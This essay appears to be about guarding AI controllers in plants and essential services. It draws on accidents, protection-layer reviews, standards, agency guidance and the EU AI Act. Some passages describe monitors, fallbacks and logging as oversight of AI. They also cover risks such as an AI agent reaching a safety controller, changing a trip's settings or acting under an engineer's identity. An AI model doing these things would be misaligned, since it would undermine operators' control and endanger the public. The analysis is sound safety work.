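In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software acted on a false sensor reading, whereas at Buncefield the automatic protection failed to act. Each aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software that could push the nose down used only one of them at a time. When that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down despite the pilots' efforts to raise it.

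Boeing changed the software to compare the two sensors and to stop acting when they disagree. This works because the aircraft can fly without the automatic adjustment. A controller that must keep running would also need a third measurement or a physical model to tell which sensor is right. Designers can also limit how far an automatic system may move the equipment without a person's approval.

Attackers can target the safety system itself. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malicious code, known as Triton. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and engineers then discovered the intrusion. If the code had run without causing that fault, the attackers might have been able to disable the automatic shutdowns while the plant appeared normal.

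An AI agent with access to the engineering software could reach a safety controller in the same way, either by mistake or under an attacker's control. A physical key that blocks reprogramming of the controller is a stronger barrier than a list of permitted commands, as long as staff leave the key in the locked position.

### Would the three measures have helped?

The verdicts in this table are judgements, since nobody can rerun the accidents with a different design.

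| Case | Typed interface | Runtime monitor | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Probably, as a contract checked before launch | Only with another source of attitude data | Unlikely |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes, with a unit check | Unlikely | Probably |
| Security update, 2024 | Yes, if it covered the receiving program | Unlikely, since the crash was immediate | Only to limit a staged release |
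| Network outage, 2025 | Only with a response to a rejected file | Yes, with the last good file as fallback | Only to speed up the repair |
| Blackout, 2003 | No | Possibly, by checking the alarm program | Possibly |
| Milford Haven | No | Possibly, with a flow comparison | Probably |
| Buncefield | No | Only with a second measurement | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Unlikely | Yes, if it compared both sensors | A second sensor was already there |
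| Triton | Partly, by closing routes to the controller | No | Only to detect the intrusion sooner |

Typed interfaces would have helped most where one program misread another's data, but little where an instrument was wrong or operators lacked information. A plant whose main hazards are stuck valves and drifting gauges should therefore spend money first on measurements and a working trip, even if its AI vendor offers an excellent schema.

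### When the mistakes were made

A collection of incidents gives a broader view than a few famous cases. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses failures of industrial control systems and keeps the incident analysis from its 1995 edition. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes of the 34 incidents in that analysis.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
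|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Almost two-thirds of the incidents therefore had a primary cause that was present before normal operation began. Type checkers and proofs are least able to reduce the largest group, because they cannot supply a requirement that the engineers forgot, such as Ariane 5's trajectory.

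The share of incidents attributed to later changes may be more worrying for AI, because every retraining of a model is a change after commissioning. The study cannot show how much retraining would add to that share, because its incidents are more than thirty years old. HSE maintained in 2003 that the lessons still applied despite advances in technology. That is reasonable for forgotten requirements and careless changes, but it does not justify using the percentages to predict failures in learned models.

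The sample is also small. The 44% is 15 of 34 incidents, and even if those 34 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. Each incident counts under only one primary cause, although several causes can contribute to one accident, as design, installation and maintenance did at Buncefield.

### Hindsight, selection and missing successes

Investigators know which fault mattered, so the missing safeguard looks obvious to them. The designers of Ariane 5 had to find that fault among thousands of other potential problems, which their reviews had handled successfully, as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged. The verdicts in the table above share this hindsight bias, because each assumes a check chosen to fit a known fault. Adding every check suggested by a past accident would make a system more complicated, with more false alarms and more parts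 to maintain.

Published cases are also not a representative sample. ARIA (2015), a French database of industrial accidents, warns that its information may be biased because some sectors have more installations, closer contact with the database's managers or stricter monitoring. This can greatly distort conclusions. Suppose overflows occur at 10 of 1,000 plants that compare their gauges with flow meters and at 5 of 100 plants that do not. Two-thirds of the accident reports would describe plants that made the comparison, although those plants were one-fifth as likely to have an overflow.

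Of the cases above, only the November 2025 outage involved a learned model, and the failure came from the model's input file and the software that read it. None of these investigations covers a case in which a model's wrong output harmed an essential service. They are good evidence for testing interfaces and fallbacks, but they cannot show whether the safeguards would work if a model made plausible mistakes for weeks.

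Accident reports also omit most occasions when a safeguard worked. A trip that fails once in 100 demands may lead to one public investigation and 99 shutdowns that appear only in the plant's own records. Without those records, nobody can calculate the trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

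## What inspectors, standards bodies and regulators accept

Plants seldom publish how often their safeguards fail, so inspectors, standards committees and regulators have to decide what to accept on incomplete evidence. They have long experience with ordinary control systems and little with AI, and they mostly judge AI by applying lessons from the older equipment.

### Layered protection as companies practise it

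After the Buncefield explosion, companies that store petrol and similar fuels sent the British regulator HSE their layers of protection analyses for tank overfill. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) assessed 15 of these for HSE in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, described seven in detail, and found problems in most of them.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Counting one device twice | A gauge failure starts the overfill, and the same gauge's alarm gets credit for stopping it |
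| Crediting things that are not layers | Staff training, fire alarms and emergency procedures |
| Copying generic figures | Human error rates from the tables in IEC 61511, with no evidence from the site |
| Splitting one cause into several steps | Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent |
| Leaving out part of a layer | A failure probability that omits the valve, or the pumps on the ship delivering the fuel |

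One company multiplied its risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which together made the risk look ten times smaller. If these factors applied to every cause of overfill, removing them would change the company's final figure from about 1 in 21,000 years to 1 in 2,100. But the reviewers thought the company had also erred in the other direction, by assuming too pessimistically that its gauging system failed dangerously every two years.

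At 11 of the 15 sites, both protection layers were alarms that needed an operator to respond. Two independent layers, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, would fail together 1% of the time. If one operator answers both alarms and is away from the screen 5% of the time, the pair fails at least 5% of the time.

Poor calculations did not always lead to poor decisions. Consultants did most of the studies and generally recommended better overfill protection anyway. One company later decided to install a SIL 2 system even though its figures showed no need for improvement. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, and it varied a single assumption.

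Chambers and colleagues judged documents, which they took at face value, and did not measure how often the tanks overflowed. The 15 studies they reviewed can't give an error rate for the whole industry, but a later review, *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011), found similar problems in analyses that companies submitted after new guidance in December 2009. One engineer did not know where his company's human error figures came from, only that the company had always used them. Other studies used data on offshore blowouts to estimate the chance that a petrol cloud would ignite. The review does not count the errors, so they may have become rarer, but the guidance had not eliminated them.

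They also describe a mistake that an AI supplier could easily repeat, which is to apply a limit meant for the whole function to a single component. Suppose a gauge has 3.5 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 1.5 and the valve 5. Each is below the limit of 10 that IEC 61511 sets for ordinary control, but together they reach it. A low error rate for a model alone is therefore little evidence that the control loop around it is reliable.

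These reviews weaken the comparison between AI safeguards and layered protection. A monitor that has a proof but relies on a doubtful gauge should be compared with protection layers as companies build and assess them, and the independence of those layers may be just as doubtful.

### Architectures for AI near a safety function

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is best known for sorting uses of AI by how close they are to a safety function. It also describes three ways to build a system around a learned model, and designers can combine them.

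| Architecture | How it works | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up with switching | A detector finds suspicious inputs, outputs or internal signals and hands control to a back-up without AI | A fallback controller closes the inlet |
| Supervision within limits | A conventional function confines the AI's commands to a safe range | The permitted inflow shrinks as the level rises |
| Redundancy with voting | Software combines the outputs of several models | Three models choose the inflow |

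The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the report warns that, in these designs, simple limits on inputs are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when a model has many inputs. It also warns that if the limits on the AI's commands are too tight, the AI merely imitates the limiter and the plant gains nothing from the AI. The detector may be a learned model, but its designers then have to justify its independence from the model it checks.

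The report's advice on redundancy is more optimistic than the experiments support. It suggests that separately trained models are unlikely to fail on the same cases, but Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, found many more joint failures than they would expect if failures were independent. Its remedies include using different teams, training data, sensors and hardware, and running simulations to show that the models do not share failures. To show with 95% confidence that two models fail together on fewer than 1 in a million fills, engineers would need about 3 million representative fills without a joint failure. Switching and supervision have better support because their safety can depend on a conventional device.

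TR 5469 draws on published research and the agreement of its committee. It contains no requirements, so a plant cannot claim compliance just by choosing one of the architectures it lists.

### Standards under revision

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, contains very little about AI. Its entry on AI concerns AI used for fault correction, but *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the standard more broadly as not recommending AI above SIL 1. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, not a ban, and a designer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC.

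National committees finished their final vote on part 1 of the new edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies in its scope how the standard relates to AI and refers readers to outside guidance. It also adds more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who check safety work, which would both help with the errors in the fuel-tank analyses. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to part 2, which covers hardware.

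An earlier draft of part 1, from the British standards body BSI, proposed different treatment for three classes of software. The standard would cover class I, which engineers can assess by existing methods. It would cover class II, which needs additional methods, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would exclude class III, for which no adequate methods are known, although the hardware running it could still have a safety integrity level (SIL). A buyer could easily misread that rating as covering the software's decisions. A SIL 3 computer rarely corrupts a calculation, but it will still carry out a neural network's wrong decision to keep filling a tank.

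TS 22440 is the successor to TR 5469 and has three parts:

- Part 1 sets requirements. Its scope, in the German project description, includes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI tools used to develop safety functions.
- Part 2 gives guidance on the same uses. According to the proposal for part 2, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together.
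- Part 3 gives examples. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft on 11 April 2026.

The example tank, with an AI controller and a conventional trip, fits the scope of part 1. If the final IEC 61508 keeps the draft's wording, designers of class II systems will depend on TS 22440 for the requirements that matter most to them. Until that specification is complete, they have to agree on methods with their assessors. Even the completed specification will be based on expert opinion, because too few AI safety functions are in service to provide failure rates.

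### Advice from nine national agencies

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight other agencies is the most direct official advice on AI in operational technology, and following it is voluntary. An oil company, five technology and security companies and Australian infrastructure operators contributed to it. Its recommendations are based on the experience of the agencies and these contributors rather than on experiments comparing the alternatives.

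The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They don't forbid such control, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Human approval is hard to apply to a fast loop. The AI on the tank makes 8,640 decisions a day, too many for anyone to review individually. An operator could instead approve a plan for each of the day's seven fills, or any change to the AI's limits, while a monitor checks the individual commands. The benefit of this is uncertain because nobody has published a good test of operators checking AI advice in a plant. Human intervention can also make things worse. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious,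 unaware that there is black ice on the road. An operator might likewise override the AI on the tank when it has slowed the inflow to allow for a worn valve.

The evidence for the agencies' other main recommendations is stronger. They want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for when to do so. Cloudflare's 2025 outage shows what can happen when a system detects a bad file but has no fallback ready. But operators have to keep practising manual control, because CISA expects heavy reliance on AI to erode their skills.

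The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI without giving it permanent inbound access. A cloud controller such as Google's cooling system still needs a return path for its commands, and its owner has to protect that path.

Finally, the agencies recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. If an agent uses an engineer's account, the logs may attribute its changes to the trip's settings to the engineer. A separate identity prevents this, provided the agent cannot get the engineer's password.

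In the United States, NIST has begun work on more detailed advice. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated 7 April 2026, outlines a profile that is meant to help operators state what they need from AI suppliers in terms the suppliers can act on. Its examples include robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant monitors that detect when conditions leave the range in which engineers verified them. Both match measures with good support in theory and simulation. The document is a concept note with no tests or thresholds, and in it NIST asks industry for use cases and for gaps in existing guidance. It therefore shows what NIST considers important, but inspectors cannot yet use it to judge whether a particular plant is acceptable.

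### Nuclear plants, grids and aircraft

Regulators of different industries trust different safeguards, largely because the industries differ in how easily they can stop.

| | Nuclear plants | Electricity grids | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop? | Yes, but the reactor still needs cooling | Not without harming customers | Not in flight |
| Main safeguard | Separate safety systems | Trained operators, spare capacity and automatic protection | Verified functions and recovery to safe flight |
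| Hardest case for AI | Sharing equipment with a safety system | The same error at many sites | A recovery that is unsafe to start |

IEC (2026) replaces the 2011 edition of IEC 61513, the standard on instrumentation and control in nuclear plants. It covers both new plants and upgrades to old ones, so a plant's age does not exempt a utility that adds AI to the control room. Canada requires safety systems to be completely separate from control systems. Under that rule, an AI could advise operators or even adjust ordinary equipment, but not through the valves that a safety system uses.

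In the United States, NERC's legally binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid require certified operators in control rooms, controlled changes to important computers, and a grid that can survive the loss of any single major line or generator. These rules protect well against an AI that wrongly disconnects one generator, but less well against one that makes the same mistake at ten power stations in the same minute, because grid operators normally keep reserves for the largest likely single loss.

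Aviation, with its ASTM standard, is the most open to runtime monitors. But a monitor is accepted only if it meets the highest assurance level that the function it guards would have needed. A plant that copied the design without meeting that condition would lose most of the benefit.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data and keep technical documentation. The systems must record events automatically, allow human oversight and have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

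These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

The Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water pressure monitor. An AI trip on the town's tank fits that description. The AI that controls the inflow fits it less well because the tank cannot fill without a controller, even though this AI is more likely to cause an overflow. The Act's formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people, so a cautious supplier would treat the controller as high-risk too.

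For infrastructure, the Act lets suppliers assess their own compliance. The law therefore relies on suppliers' documents much like the fuel companies' analyses, in which outside reviewers found many errors. Market authorities can ask to see these documents, but a plant that wants an independent opinion may have to arrange one itself.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case puts the whole safety argument in one place. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. A short case for the solvent tank might run as follows:

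- **Claim:** the tank overflows less than once in 10,000 years.
- **Argument:** the AI begins at most 0.1 overfills a year, and an independent trip fails to stop at most 1 in 1,000 of them.
- **Evidence:** three years of operation on ten identical tanks without an overfill, the trip's test records, and drawings that show a separate gauge and valve.

The multiplication is easy, but a reviewer should also ask whether the plant has retrained the AI since those three years, whether one technician calibrates both gauges, and whether the AI can access the trip's settings. Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters" and want engineers to search for them deliberately. If the engineers cannot resolve one, they have to change the design or weaken the claim.

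The method has no failure rate of its own. A persuasive assurance case can still be wrong, and Strigini's warning about expensive analyses applies to it as much as to a calculation. The advantage of an assurance case is that an outsider can find the weak step. In several of the fuel-tank studies, by contrast, Chambers and colleagues could not even tell what risk the company's target referred to.

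### Where to place the trust

Bloomfield and Rushby would shift as much trust as possible from the AI to simpler systems that guard it. They ask for strong arguments about the assumptions behind those guards, because failures in modern aircraft have come from flawed assumptions of this kind. One objection is that many guards need AI themselves. A guard that looks for people near a machine has to recognise a person, which no simple program does well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the difficulty and recommend diverse sensors and narrow operating conditions for such guards. The objection has less force in a process plant, because a float switch can detect a high liquid level without a learned model.

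Advocates of runtime assurance, such as Brat and Pai, see it as a practical route to certification because regulators can examine a small monitor and fallback thoroughly while engineers keep improving the AI. The main objection is that the monitor's proof depends on gauges, valves and a plant model that may all be wrong. Advocates can answer that every controller, including a human one, depends on these, and that a monitor at least makes the dependence explicit. That answer justifies using a monitor, but not counting one that shares the AI's gauge as an independent protection layer.

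A stricter position is to keep AI out of safety functions altogether. The nine agencies hold this position for language models, and the standards that forbid AI apply it more broadly. Such a ban could make a plant less safe, because a learned model might spot a small gas leak on camera before any fixed detector does. Supporters of the ban can reply that the plant may still install the model as an extra alarm and claim no credit for it. This works as long as the model cannot disable another safeguard or flood the operators with false alarms.

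For the solvent tank, these positions lead to nearly the same design, with a conventional trip behind the AI and perhaps a monitor in front of the trip. They differ when stopping is dangerous. On a grid or a town's water supply, keeping AI out of the trip doesn't give the operator a safe way to keep running, so the operator also needs a verified fallback and a convincing argument that it will work from any state the AI can put the system in. If nobody can make that argument, the AI should only advise, and the conventional system should keep control.

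### Resilience beyond a single plant

These positions all concern individual plants. In their December 2026 proposals for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, Pendleton and colleagues ask whether essential services as a whole can withstand AI failures. They want governments and companies to apply established practice for introducing risky technology now, before AI is so embedded that changing course costs too much. They base this on a year of research and experience with earlier technologies. They compare AI adoption to utilities connecting their systems to the internet from the 1990s, which has left them struggling with attacks ever since. The analogy doesn't measure AI risk, but the point about cost is sound, because a separate gauge and valve are much easier to fit while a tank is being designed than after it is built.

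They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since data centres need electricity, water and communications. If a grid operator relies on a model in a data centre powered by the same grid, a blackout could disable the model just when the operator needs it to restore supply. Back-up generators reduce this risk while their fuel lasts, but a fallback controller at the site removes the dependence. An assurance case that covers only the model and its monitor could easily miss this shared cause of failure.

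Relying on a few suppliers creates a similar problem. In a country with 100 water works, the AI at each might fail for one day every ten years. If the works fail independently, the country has about ten such days a year, usually at one works at a time, and neighbours can send staff or water. If all 100 use the same hosted model and it fails for everyone at once, the average number of failures is the same, but every works needs help on the same day. The country could therefore be badly exposed even if each works had a sound case for its own safety.

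A town can lose its water because an ordinary controller fails, even if every trip works. The proposals from Pendleton and colleagues are therefore most useful as a supplement to the view that AI should stay out of safety functions, because that view does not address such failures. They help less with the choice between a monitor, a typed interface and a separate trip, which still depends on the hazards of the particular plant.
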